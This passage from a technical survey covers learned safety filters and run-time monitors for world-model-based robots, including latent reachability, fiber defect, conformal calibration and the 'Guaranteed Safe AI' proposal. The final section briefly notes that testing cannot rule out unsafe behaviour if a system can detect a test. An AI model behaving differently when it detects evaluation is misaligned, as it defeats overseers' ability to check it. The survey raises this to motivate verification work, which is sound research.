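*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) describes an early filter, which adds a network to a Dreamer world model to label each latent state as safe or unsafe, so nobody has to describe the environment by hand. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a later Dreamer model to predict what would follow an action before allowing it. A filter that predicts only a fixed number of steps ahead can miss harm that comes later, as with the dangerous road in the previous section. Newer filters are trained in advance to identify latent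 states from which failure is unavoidable.

### Learning a filter in imagination

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built such a filter for a robot arm that must handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. It would be very hard to write an equation for how sweets slide out of a soft bag, but a person can easily recognise a spill in a picture. Their method has four steps.

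1. Train a world model on recordings. For the bag they used 1,300, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were careful lifts and 150 were spills.
2. Label the images in which a failure is visible, and train a *failure classifier* ℓ(*z*) that is positive for safe latents and negative for failures.
3. Learn a value function *V*(*z*) that is negative wherever failure is unavoidable.
4. While the robot runs, predict the latent that the proposed action leads to. If its value is above a threshold, carry out the action. If not, let the backup policy choose the action that leads to the highest value.

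The value function has to satisfy the *safety Bellman equation*,

*V*(*z*) = min{ ℓ(*z*), max E[*V*(*z*′)] },

where *z*′ is the next latent, the maximum is over all actions, and E averages over the model's randomness. The minimum keeps the worst moment of the run, and the maximum assumes that the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation from the section on proofs, applied to latents.

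For the braking vehicle, let ℓ be the distance to the wall, negative beyond it. At 12 m/s and 11 m from the wall, ℓ is 11, so the classifier does not flag the state. But the vehicle needs 12 m to stop, so *V* is −1. At the same speed and 13 m from the wall, *V* is 1. If the policy's proposed action there is to coast for 0.1 seconds, the vehicle would end up 11.8 m from the wall with a *V* of −0.2, so a filter with a threshold of zero would brake instead.

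A latent with hundreds of numbers is far too large for a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues learn *V* by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Each imagined run starts from the encoding of a real recorded image and is short, 25 steps in one test, because the model drifts away from its training data over longer runs. They also replace the right-hand side of the equation with

(1 − γ)ℓ(*z*) + γ min{ ℓ(*z*), max E[*V*(*z*′)] },

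where γ is a discount factor below 1. An exact calculation with this version converges to a single answer, though a neural network only approximates it.

The first test of the filter used a simulated car that has to steer round an obstacle, because the exact solution to this problem is known. The latent filter succeeded from 240 of the 250 states tested, in all of which the car could still avoid the obstacle. A filter trained in the same way, but using the car's true state, succeeded from 246. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a block without knocking over its neighbours. In one run, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

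On the real robot, the team trained a deliberately bad policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four runs lost one sweet each. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as bags, but the dynamics model had no data on how they move.

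They state that the method has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Even a perfect value function would establish only P, safety in the model. The filter also can't anticipate outcomes the world model hasn't learned to predict, so the training data must include failures.

The average in the Bellman equation is another weakness. Suppose an action leads to a latent with a value of 1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. The average is 0.8, so a filter that uses this average with the real robot's threshold of 0.3 would accept an action that dooms the robot 10% of the time. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) replaces the average with the worst next latent in a set of plausible ones. The set has to exclude latents that represent physically impossible states, or the worst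 case would make almost every action look unsafe. In tests of safety filtering on a real robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

### Two margins between the latent and reality

A proof that the latent stays in a safe region doesn't by itself show that the robot is safe. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out what else it needs. Let *enc*(*x*) be the latent of the real state *x*. They encode the real next state and compare it with the latent that the model predicted. The *latent dynamics error* δ is the largest difference between the two,

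‖*enc*(*f*(*x*, π(*z*))) − *g*(*z*, π(*z*))‖ ≤ δ, where *z* = *enc*(*x*),

for every *x* in a stated set. This is claim M restated for latents. A barrier function on the latent can protect the real system if it keeps a margin proportional to δ, much like the slack that an ordinary barrier needs. The appeal of the approach is that the verifier works with the latent's few variables instead of all the physical ones.

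Lutkus and colleagues also require that no unsafe state produce a latent in the protected region. A small δ does not ensure this. Suppose the braking vehicle's encoder reads a single photograph, so the latent records the distance to the wall but not the speed. At 10 m from the wall, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s can stop with 9.7 m to spare, while one at 12 m/s will hit the wall. Both have the same latent, so every filter on that latent treats them alike.

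The states that share a latent form its *fiber*. *Latent Safety Filters* measures how much safety can vary within one. Let *h*(*x*) be the true safety margin, which is negative for unsafe states, and choose a reference state *x*_z on each fiber. The *fiber defect* is

*D*(*z*) = sup [*h*(*x*_z) − *h*(*x*)],

the furthest that safety can fall below its reference value among the states *x* that are on the fiber and that the system can reach. For the vehicle, let *h* be the predicted final gap. At 10 m it is 9.7 m for the slow vehicle and −2 m for the fast one. If the slow vehicle is the reference and 12 m/s is the top speed, the fiber defect is 11.7 m.

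Now suppose that the latent barrier *B* never exceeds *h* at the reference states, and that it starts no lower than −*L*_Bδ/α, the level that model error alone permits. The real system then satisfies

*h*(*x*) ≥ −(*L*_Bδ/α + *D*max)

at all times, where *D*max is the largest fiber defect. To guarantee that *h* never becomes negative, the engineer has to subtract both margins from *B* and prove the barrier condition again for the result.

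In the photograph example, the missing speed would show up as model error, because speed determines how quickly the distance changes. Some omissions cause no model error. *Latent Safety Filters* describes a simulated pole balanced on a cart, with an encoder that keeps the pole's motion and discards the cart's. Without friction, the cart's position and speed don't affect the pole, so a model of the latent can be exact. In two runs, the latents and motor commands were identical throughout, but one cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the other left the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. No monitor that receives only latents and actions can distinguish these runs, however much data its developers have.

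Discarding information does less harm if the discarded quantity settles by itself, because the fiber defect then stays finite. A certificate becomes impossible when the quantity is invisible in the latent state, grows over time and can reduce safety without limit.

The paper also compares 30 pairs of small learned encoders for the cart and pole. One encoder in each pair was trained with an extra term that rewarded keeping the cart's position recoverable from the latent. The encoders trained without this term had a lower average model error, 0.96 compared with 1.29, though the ranges overlapped, so an engineer judging by model error alone might have preferred them. But their median fiber defect was 0.80, compared with 0.03 for the encoders trained with the term, on a scale where *h* is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends.

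After both margins were subtracted, the bound still left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra term. It left none for the 29 encoders without the term whose controllers kept the cart on the track. The result depends on the barrier's recovery rate α. At a quarter of that rate, only 3 of the 30 encoders with the term had a usable region. All 59 controllers kept the cart on the track during the tests, so the encoders differed in what an engineer could guarantee about them, not in how safely they behaved. The margins are estimated from samples, so even the 29 usable regions are not certified safe.

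### Three filters in a maze

Calculating the fiber defect requires access to the true state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, replace it with a quantity calculated only from recorded actions labelled as safe or hazardous. They group similar latents and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous action. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least this share of the safe actions to reject every recorded hazardous action.

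The test takes place in a simulated U-shaped maze with one randomly placed block, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The encoders receive two successive camera images and the ball's position and speed, so only the images show where the block is. Each action is a series of five pushes, and the backup policy is to brake. An action is a hazard if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows.

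The three filters use the same planner and world model but check the planner's actions with different latents.

- The planner latent comes from the planner's own world model, which had no safety labels in its training.
- The jointly trained latent comes from a version of that world model that also learned to predict the safety labels.
- The safety latent comes from a separate encoder that learned only from the safety labels.

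To test whether each latent representation retains information about the block, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball, goal and action, but the block's position makes the action hazardous in one and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
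|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The filter on the planner latent gave the same result for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had left it out of the latent. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped only a little.

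The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many cells, it fell to about 85% for the planner latent and 37% for the safety latent. The overlap also doesn't predict how many safe actions a trained filter will refuse, because a classifier can distinguish actions within a cell and the calibrated filters may accept a few hazards.

The last row of the table shows results from running the planner in the maze, for the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from the goal. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 37% of all 150 episodes ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% with it touching the block. The filter on the safety latent reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The planner-latent filter had fewer wall contacts (1%) and slightly more block contacts (3%). It reduced wall contacts partly by braking so often that the ball reached neither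 a goal nor an obstacle in 61% of the 109 episodes. The safety latent therefore gave the best combination of safety and usefulness, though not the fewest contacts.

In these runs, the filter on the safety latent used a different classifier from the one in the other rows. On the recorded data, that classifier rejected 19% of safe actions and separated 79% of the scene pairs. All the results come from one maze and one world model.

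### How three different filters meet the same 2% bound

Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold by conformal calibration. A classifier gives every proposed action a risk score, and the filter refuses actions that score at or above the threshold. The team took one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes and set the threshold at the 11th lowest of the hazards' scores. If a new hazard is exchangeable with those 598, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 599. The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score is among the lowest 11, which has a probability of 11/599, or about 1.8%.

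This argument doesn't depend on how good the scores are. A classifier that scored actions at random would also meet the bound, because the filter would refuse about 98% of all actions, safe or not. If a latent mixes safe states with hazardous ones, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold has to be so strict that the filter refuses many safe actions.

The bound is also an average over all hazards. A filter can predict wall hazards from the ball's position and speed without detecting the block. The filter on the planner latent therefore met the 2% bound overall while accepting 15.3% of block hazards. Both figures can hold only if block hazards were rare, probably at most about an eighth of all hazards. A 2% bound for block hazards requires calibrating on block hazards alone, which would make the filter on the planner latent refuse even more safe actions.

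Calibration requires recorded failures, with at least 49 for a bound of 2%, 99 for 1%, and 999 for 0.1%. A simulator can supply these easily, but a real robot would have to spill or break something each time.

The 2% applies to one hazardous proposal, so if the planner makes 30 independent hazardous proposals in a working day, the filter has a 45% chance of accepting at least one. The recorded actions in the maze were random, whereas the planner searches for actions that lead to the goal, so its hazards may not be exchangeable with the recorded ones. A planner whose world model omits the block might propose more block hazards than random actions would produce. Mootz and colleagues leave this to future work. Engineers can also adapt a filter to the prediction errors they observe while the agent acts, as the next section explains.

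The guarantee also requires a backup policy that keeps the system safe after the filter blocks an action. In the maze, the backup policy was braking. The braking vehicle's filter would have to block coasting while there is still room to stop.

### When the camera cannot see the danger

A separate encoder can keep information that the planner's encoder discards, but it can't recover information missing from the images. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied this problem with a real robot arm.

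In one task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax gets hotter than 72°C. A filter trained on ordinary colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also received infrared images lifted it every time.

In a simulated version of the task, such a filter learned the wrong behaviour. The vehicle started on a hot surface, and colour images revealed overheating only after it had left that surface. Because the world model never predicted an image of an overheated vehicle while the vehicle stayed on the surface, the filter trained on colour images learned to keep it there, and the vehicle overheated.

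Kim and colleagues then trained a world model that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared images too. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. It had learned that lifting prevents overheating, but it couldn't measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter with infrared input.

In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either full of rice or empty. The camera can detect a spill, but its images don't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only model predicted a less than 20% chance of one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

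The team calibrated both filters on 50 recorded spills to accept at most 12% of the actions that lead to a spill. After calibration, the camera-only filter refused any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with the touch sensor had a limit of 24%. In 50 new trials with full bottles, each filter allowed seven spills, or 14%, close to the target. With empty bottles, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of pours and the filter with touch allowed 60%. As in the maze, calibration gave both filters about the same rate of missed hazards, but the filter with less information refused more safe actions.

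### Planning inside calibrated bounds

These calibrated filters control the error rate for one proposed action or short sequence at a time. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) instead seek a guarantee for every step of a plan. Their method plans at each step. In their safety tests, the encoder reduces each image to between 5 and 12 numbers, and the world model predicts from these numbers and their latest changes.

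1. Around each predicted latent, draw an ellipsoid wide enough to contain the prediction error with probability 1 − *p*/*T*, where *T* is the number of steps in the plan and *p* is the permitted chance of any error escaping.
2. Choose a plan and a feedback controller together, and compute a tube around the plan that contains every run whose errors stay inside the ellipsoids.
3. Require the whole tube to stay where a calibrated failure classifier gives safe scores, and where latents resemble the calibration data.

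The chance that at least one of the *T* errors falls outside its ellipsoid is at most *T* × *p*/*T* = *p*. The latents therefore stay inside the tube with probability at least 1 − *p*. If a plan has ten steps and *p* is 10%, each ellipsoid has to contain 99% of errors.

The team compared this planner with a version without tubes and with their own implementation of Nakamura and colleagues' filter. The table shows the percentage of simulated runs that met the safety requirement.

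| Safety requirement | With tubes | Without tubes | Filter of Nakamura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a two-joint arm out of a forbidden range | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a gripped cube below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Move a rope past an obstacle without touching it | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The tubes made little difference to planning time, but planning still took about 0.36 seconds per step on even the fastest task. The team also ran their world model on a pair of real robot arms holding a rope, but only with the ordinary planner, which had no safety constraints.

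The theorem assumes that errors during the robot's run are exchangeable with the calibration errors, even though the planner chooses the actions. It also assumes that the ellipsoids the planner computes along the planned path are large enough for the path the robot actually takes. Finally, the proof treats deviations from the plan as if they followed a linear approximation of the network. The calibrated ellipsoids cover the network's prediction errors but not the error of that approximation.

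Even if all of this holds, the theorem applies only to latents. The robot's actual safety depends on the failure classifier, which has a separate error rate and can't distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one with the same latent. Nath and colleagues do not add a margin for the fiber defect.

The paper's main text describes the calibration data as held out, but according to an appendix, the data came from the same expert runs that trained the models. The ellipsoids may therefore be too small, for the same reason as VELM's error bound. The permitted error rate, also given in the appendix, is 10% for the arm and the cube but 40% for the rope, so the theorem guarantees only that the rope's latents stay inside the tube with a probability of at least 60%. The tests are stronger evidence for the rope, since 35 runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below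 about 8% under the simulated conditions.

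## Checking the model while the agent acts

Most of the checks described so far take place before the agent starts work. Once it is acting, the agent can observe what each action did, and a *run-time monitor* compares that result with the model's prediction. The safety claim then becomes that the policy is safe as long as the model is accurate, and the monitor reports when it no longer is.

Checking M in advance means showing that it is true for every state and action the policy might reach. A monitor checks M only for the state and action that have just occurred, so nobody has to predict where the agent will go. The drawback is that the check comes after the action.

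### Turning a proof into monitors

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) derive monitors from a safety proof. They model the system as a loop in which a controller picks one of several permitted actions and differential equations describe how the machine then moves. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof that this loop never leaves the safe states, and the tool ModelPlex then produces two tests.

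- The *controller monitor* checks, before each action, that the proof covers it.
- The *model monitor* checks, after each action, that the equations could have produced the observed change.

Both tests are arithmetic formulas, which ModelPlex proves correct. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at speed *v* and then brakes fully for *t* seconds. The model monitor requires the new speed to be *v* − 6*t* and the distance travelled to be *vt* − 3*t*². On the wet road, the speed after the first 0.1 seconds is 11.6 m/s instead of 11.4, so the test fails. A test this exact would also fail on a dry road whenever a sensor was slightly off. A practical model therefore must allow a range of decelerations, and the proof must cover all of them.

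The proof shows which actions are safe but not which is best, so a learning algorithm chooses among the safe ones. Fulton and Platzer proved that if the environment always behaves as the model allows, every state the learner reaches is safe, even during training and with any learning algorithm. If the model monitor has passed at every step so far, the current state is safe, but the state after the next action may not be, because the environment might then behave in a way the model doesn't allow.

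When the monitor detects that the model doesn't match what happens, the method lets the learner take any action, because a proof about a wrong model gives no reason to trust the actions it permits or to forbid the others. The learner can then try to return to familiar conditions, but it has no safety guarantee while it does so.

Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated cruise control that must follow another car without hitting or losing it. They trained one policy with the monitors and one without, then ran both from 12,848 starting states. In a second environment, a disturbance missing from the model had a 5% chance of moving the cars 2 units closer together. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

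| Environment | Monitors in training | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | Yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | No | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With disturbance | Yes | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With disturbance | No | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitored policy was safe mainly because it braked too much, and it lost the other car from 96% of starting states. The unmonitored policy is a weak comparison because it still crashed from 82% of starting states, even after extensive training. The theorem doesn't cover the five crashes that happened with the disturbance. When the disturbance had a probability of 50%, rewarding the learner for returning to states where the model fits reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

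### Keeping several models and ruling them out

A year later, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaced the single model with a set of candidates, each with its own safety proof.

1. Discard every candidate whose model monitor failed on the last transition.
2. List the actions that all the remaining candidates' controller monitors permit.
3. Choose one of those actions and observe the result.

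If one of the candidate models is accurate, the method never discards it and the agent never enters an unsafe state. The method uses the robust approach from the section on keeping every model the data allow, but here the set of candidates shrinks while the agent acts.

Suppose the braking vehicle has two candidate models, a dry road with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a wet one with 4 m/s². To stop at least 1 m from the wall in either case, it has to start braking 19 m away. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the vehicle can tell from its speed which model is right. If the speed is 11.6 m/s, it keeps braking and stops 1 m from the wall. If the speed is 11.4 m/s, it discards the wet-road model, releases the brakes and brakes again 11.8 m from the wall, which also stops it 1 m away. A vehicle that kept both models would keep braking and stop 7 m from the wall.

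In the active version of the method, the agent also looks for such evidence on purpose. It sometimes prioritizes an action whose result would rule out a candidate model, provided that the action is safe according to all the remaining candidates. Fulton and Platzer proved that if such an action is available in every state for a wrong model, the agent will eventually discard that model with probability 1.

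Candidate models can come from automatic changes to an existing model, such as adding a disturbance or letting a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Each change also updates the controller and the proof. One test multiplied the cruise control's acceleration by an unknown factor that stayed fixed within each episode. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method, and earned more reward. For these simulations, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand, a step that their proofs don't cover.

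The guarantee depends on the set containing an accurate model and on that model staying accurate. If the vehicle's real deceleration is 5 m/s², the first 0.1 seconds of braking rule out both candidates, and with no models left, no action is forbidden. If the road is dry at 19 m but wet from 12 m onwards, the vehicle has already discarded the wet-road model by the time it reaches the wet section, and it hits the wall at about 6 m/s.

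Restoring the full set from time to time reduces this second risk. In another task, a simulated car first crosses an intersection with another car in it and then passes a crosswalk where a pedestrian may step out. The agent restores the full set of candidates when it moves from the intersection to the crosswalk.

### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Fulton and Platzer's monitors need equations and a state that the agent can measure. A robot that relies on cameras has neither, so its safety filter needs another sign that the world model is unreliable. A common choice is disagreement within an ensemble.

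*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this idea in a filter called UNISafe. It extends the latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues from the previous section by treating a transition as a failure whenever the ensemble's predictions differ strongly, so the backup policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards.

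In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the outcomes of 1,000 runs.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold by conformal calibration on held-out recordings. Those recordings contain only familiar transitions, so the calibration limits how often the filter raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions can be biased even in familiar situations.

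Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that this happens systematically in the type of world model that Dreamer uses. They trained the model on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and had it predict 50 steps ahead. Some predictions started from familiar states and others from states where the outputs of an ensemble of five predictors differed most. They then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the predicted ones.

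In the runs from unfamiliar states, the ensemble's disagreement began high but soon fell to the level of the familiar runs, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing. The imagined runs had drifted back to situations that resembled the training data, so the predictors agreed even though the real body was not in those situations. Ensemble disagreement can indicate whether a step from a given latent is predictable, but not whether the imagined run should have reached that latent.

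The imagined runs also overestimated the reward, probably because the trained policy did well in most of the familiar situations. When the model received a new observation at each step, its predictions of positions and rewards stayed accurate, or became accurate after a poor start. The evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots of the latents, and Berger and colleagues call it an observation rather than a definitive finding. They suspect that the way these models represent latents causes the drift. If so, a better measure of uncertainty would not be enough to fix it.

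*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a similar failure in the driving simulator CARLA. The world model lost track of obstacles when predicting future states, and disagreement within the ensemble indicated their locations no better than chance.

### Adjusting a threshold as errors arrive

A monitor that compares predictions with observations needs a threshold for how large an error is acceptable. The conformal calibration described earlier uses a fixed threshold and assumes that the data are exchangeable, but successive steps of one run are not. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) drops this assumption by changing the threshold after every prediction.

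Let α be the share of errors that may exceed the threshold. At step *t*, the method sets the threshold so that a share αₜ of the past errors lies above it. It then observes the new error and updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to raise the threshold, and each success raises αₜ by 0.01. The two balance when one prediction in five is a miss.

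Gibbs and Candès proved that, whatever process produces the data, the share of misses after *T* steps differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (*T*λ).

With these settings and a starting value α₁ of 0.2, this is 17/*T*. The share of misses can be at most 21.7% over 1,000 steps, but as high as 31% over 150 steps (ten seconds for a robot that acts 15 times a second). In a test on share prices, the adaptive intervals stayed close to their 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed ones fell well below it for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

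The result limits how many misses occur but not when. A robot could meet the 20% target over a long run and still have every miss in the seconds before an accident.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the method to latent safety filters. Its filter, ACoFi, predicts how safe an action will be, then recomputes that safety value from the next observation. If the predictions were often too high, the filter requires a larger safety margin before it lets the policy act.

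ACoFi was tested on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images. Over 1,000 steps, the safety value fell into the unsafe range 140 times on average with a fixed-threshold filter, and 20 times with ACoFi at its strictest setting. The car reached 1.16 goals per run with the fixed filter and 0.80 with ACoFi at that setting. Without any filter, it reached 5.92 goals, with 287 unsafe steps.

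These counts, like the method's guarantee, refer to the learned safety value, not actual collisions. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft" and state that it doesn't certify the backup policy. If the world model is wrong, the value function trained on it can be wrong in the same way before and after the observation, in which case its two estimates will agree.

### Comparing predicted and observed latents

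Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the model's error directly. Their filter repeats these steps.

1. Encode the new camera image and measure the distance between the resulting latent and the one the model predicted.
2. Use adaptive conformal inference on these distances to set a radius, up to a fixed cap.
3. Predict the latent that the policy's proposed action would lead to.
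4. Search all latents within the radius of that prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
5. If even that value is above the threshold, carry out the action. If not, let the backup policy act.

The filter interferes little while predictions are accurate and becomes more conservative when they are not. It starts with the largest allowed search radius because it has no observations yet. Cao and Bansal set this limit by conformal calibration on recorded runs, and it keeps the search away from physically impossible latents.

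The first test of the filter used a simulated car that has to avoid obstacles. The world model had learned from 1,500 recordings, none of which included a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. In the illustrated run, the car enters this zone at step 10.

The ensemble's disagreement barely changed and stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the collision. Disagreement depends on the current latent and the action, which both looked familiar, and not on the outcome, which was new. ACoFi's error score also stayed at zero for several steps, because its value function rated the car as increasingly safe. But the distance between predicted and observed latents rose sharply as soon as the car sped up. Cao and Bansal's filter took over early enough to steer round the obstacle, while the cars with the other filters hit it.

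In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Besides the model's ordinary errors, the team tested errors it introduced by giving the model the wrong time step or by delaying its camera images by two or four steps.

With only ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. With the artificial errors, it had the most successes and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the original latent filter. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but often because the arm stalled as UNISafe kept classifying its situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the backup policy.

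Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished when the artificial errors were present. The backup policy pulled the arm back from the vase, but the main policy had never learned to resume from there. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is better than a broken vase, since the robot can try again. This is reasonable for a robot arm at a shelf, but less so for a vehicle that stops in the middle of a busy road.

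The hardware test used a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed 40 recorded action sequences, 20 that had missed the bin and 20 that had succeeded, under three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

- Under normal conditions, all four filters prevented many of the misses.
- When the recorded actions jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and the original latent filter prevented few misses, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many.
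- When the images arrived ten steps late, or about two-thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many misses as the next best.

The replays test whether a filter intervenes in time, but they show little about whether a robot would then finish its task, because a recorded sequence doesn't change when the filter intervenes. The worst-case search more than doubled the computing time to about 40 milliseconds per step, which is still within the 67 milliseconds available.

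Cao and Bansal also prove a limit on how often the latent error can exceed the radius. With the hardware settings, the limit for a run of *T* steps is a fraction 0.45 + 17/*T* of the steps. For a ten-second run, that is 56%, and the limit holds with a probability of only 75%. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the filter than the theorem. Cao and Bansal say that the method has no formal safety guarantee.

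### When the warning comes too late

A monitor prevents an accident only if its warning arrives while the agent can still reach safety. The slippery car still had room to steer away when the warning came.

The braking vehicle can't. It approaches the wall at a steady 12 m/s, and a wet road doesn't affect its motion until it brakes. Its policy starts braking at 13 m, and 0.1 seconds later the monitor measures 11.6 m/s instead of the expected 11.4. By then the wall is 11.8 m away and the vehicle needs another 16.8 m to stop. It is already braking fully, so the warning doesn't help, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s. For a warning to be useful, the monitor needs its first evidence about the brakes while the vehicle is still about 18 m away.

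An adaptive threshold can make matters worse here. While the vehicle coasts, the model's predictions are accurate, so the radius shrinks and the filter becomes less conservative just before the vehicle needs to brake, even though accuracy while coasting is no evidence of accuracy while braking. The radius can also be slow to grow again. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, it may take five misses in a row to bring αₜ from 0.2 down to zero, where the radius reaches its cap. For a robot that acts 15 times a second, five misses take a third of a second.

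The vehicle could get the evidence in time by tapping its brakes well before 18 m, much as Fulton and Platzer's active method would. The tap has to be safe on either road, and it wouldn't detect a wet patch closer to the wall. Other hazards can't be tested harmlessly; for example, a robot can't learn how a glass breaks without breaking it.

A timely warning may not be enough, because the backup policy that takes over may depend on the same model. In the latent filters, the backup policy was trained inside the world model that has just proved wrong. An engineer can reduce this dependence by choosing a backup whose safety depends on fewer assumptions, such as stopping while there is still plenty of room.

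The filter also changes the data its calibration relies on. Cao and Bansal's theorem assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones. But when the filter intervenes, the robot takes recovery actions and reaches states that the recordings may not contain. The long-run result of Gibbs and Candès still holds, because it makes no assumption about the data, but the cap on the radius may then be too small. Cao and Bansal acknowledge the problem. Recording runs with the filter on would help, although any later change to the filter or the policy would alter the runs again.

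A mismatch also doesn't show whether the model or the observation is wrong. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses the world model's surprise to reject readings from faulty sensors, which means trusting the model over the observation. Cao and Bansal's filter treats the mismatch as the model's error, even in the test where late images caused it. Extra caution is sensible in both cases. But an agent that discards surprising images as sensor faults could also discard its first evidence of a slippery road.

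A monitor that compares predicted latents with observed ones will miss a hazard that neither represents. The cart in the previous section left its track while its latents matched the model's predictions exactly, so this monitor would have reported no error.

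## Extending model-based guarantees to general AI systems

The systems above had narrow jobs, such as stopping before a wall or carrying a bag of sweets. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose the same kind of guarantee for general AI systems, including ones more intelligent than people. They argue that testing can find unsafe behaviour but can't rule it out, especially if a system can detect a test.

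### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the model.

The verifier works like a shield, because an output reaches the world only after the verifier approves it, and nobody has to understand how the AI system produced it. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification limits the risk that anyone could use the sequence to cause harm.

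The verifier establishes P, that the system is safe according to the model. To address M, Dalrymple and colleagues also require the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to allow for more than will actually happen. This is the coverage claim from the section on robust proofs, applied to a much larger world.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

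| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world |

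A separate scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees need at least level 8. The proofs described earlier for small drone models reach level 9, which means a sound bound on the probability of failure. The video models that robots use are at level 1 on the world-model scale. The strongest verifiers therefore don't yet work with the most general world models.

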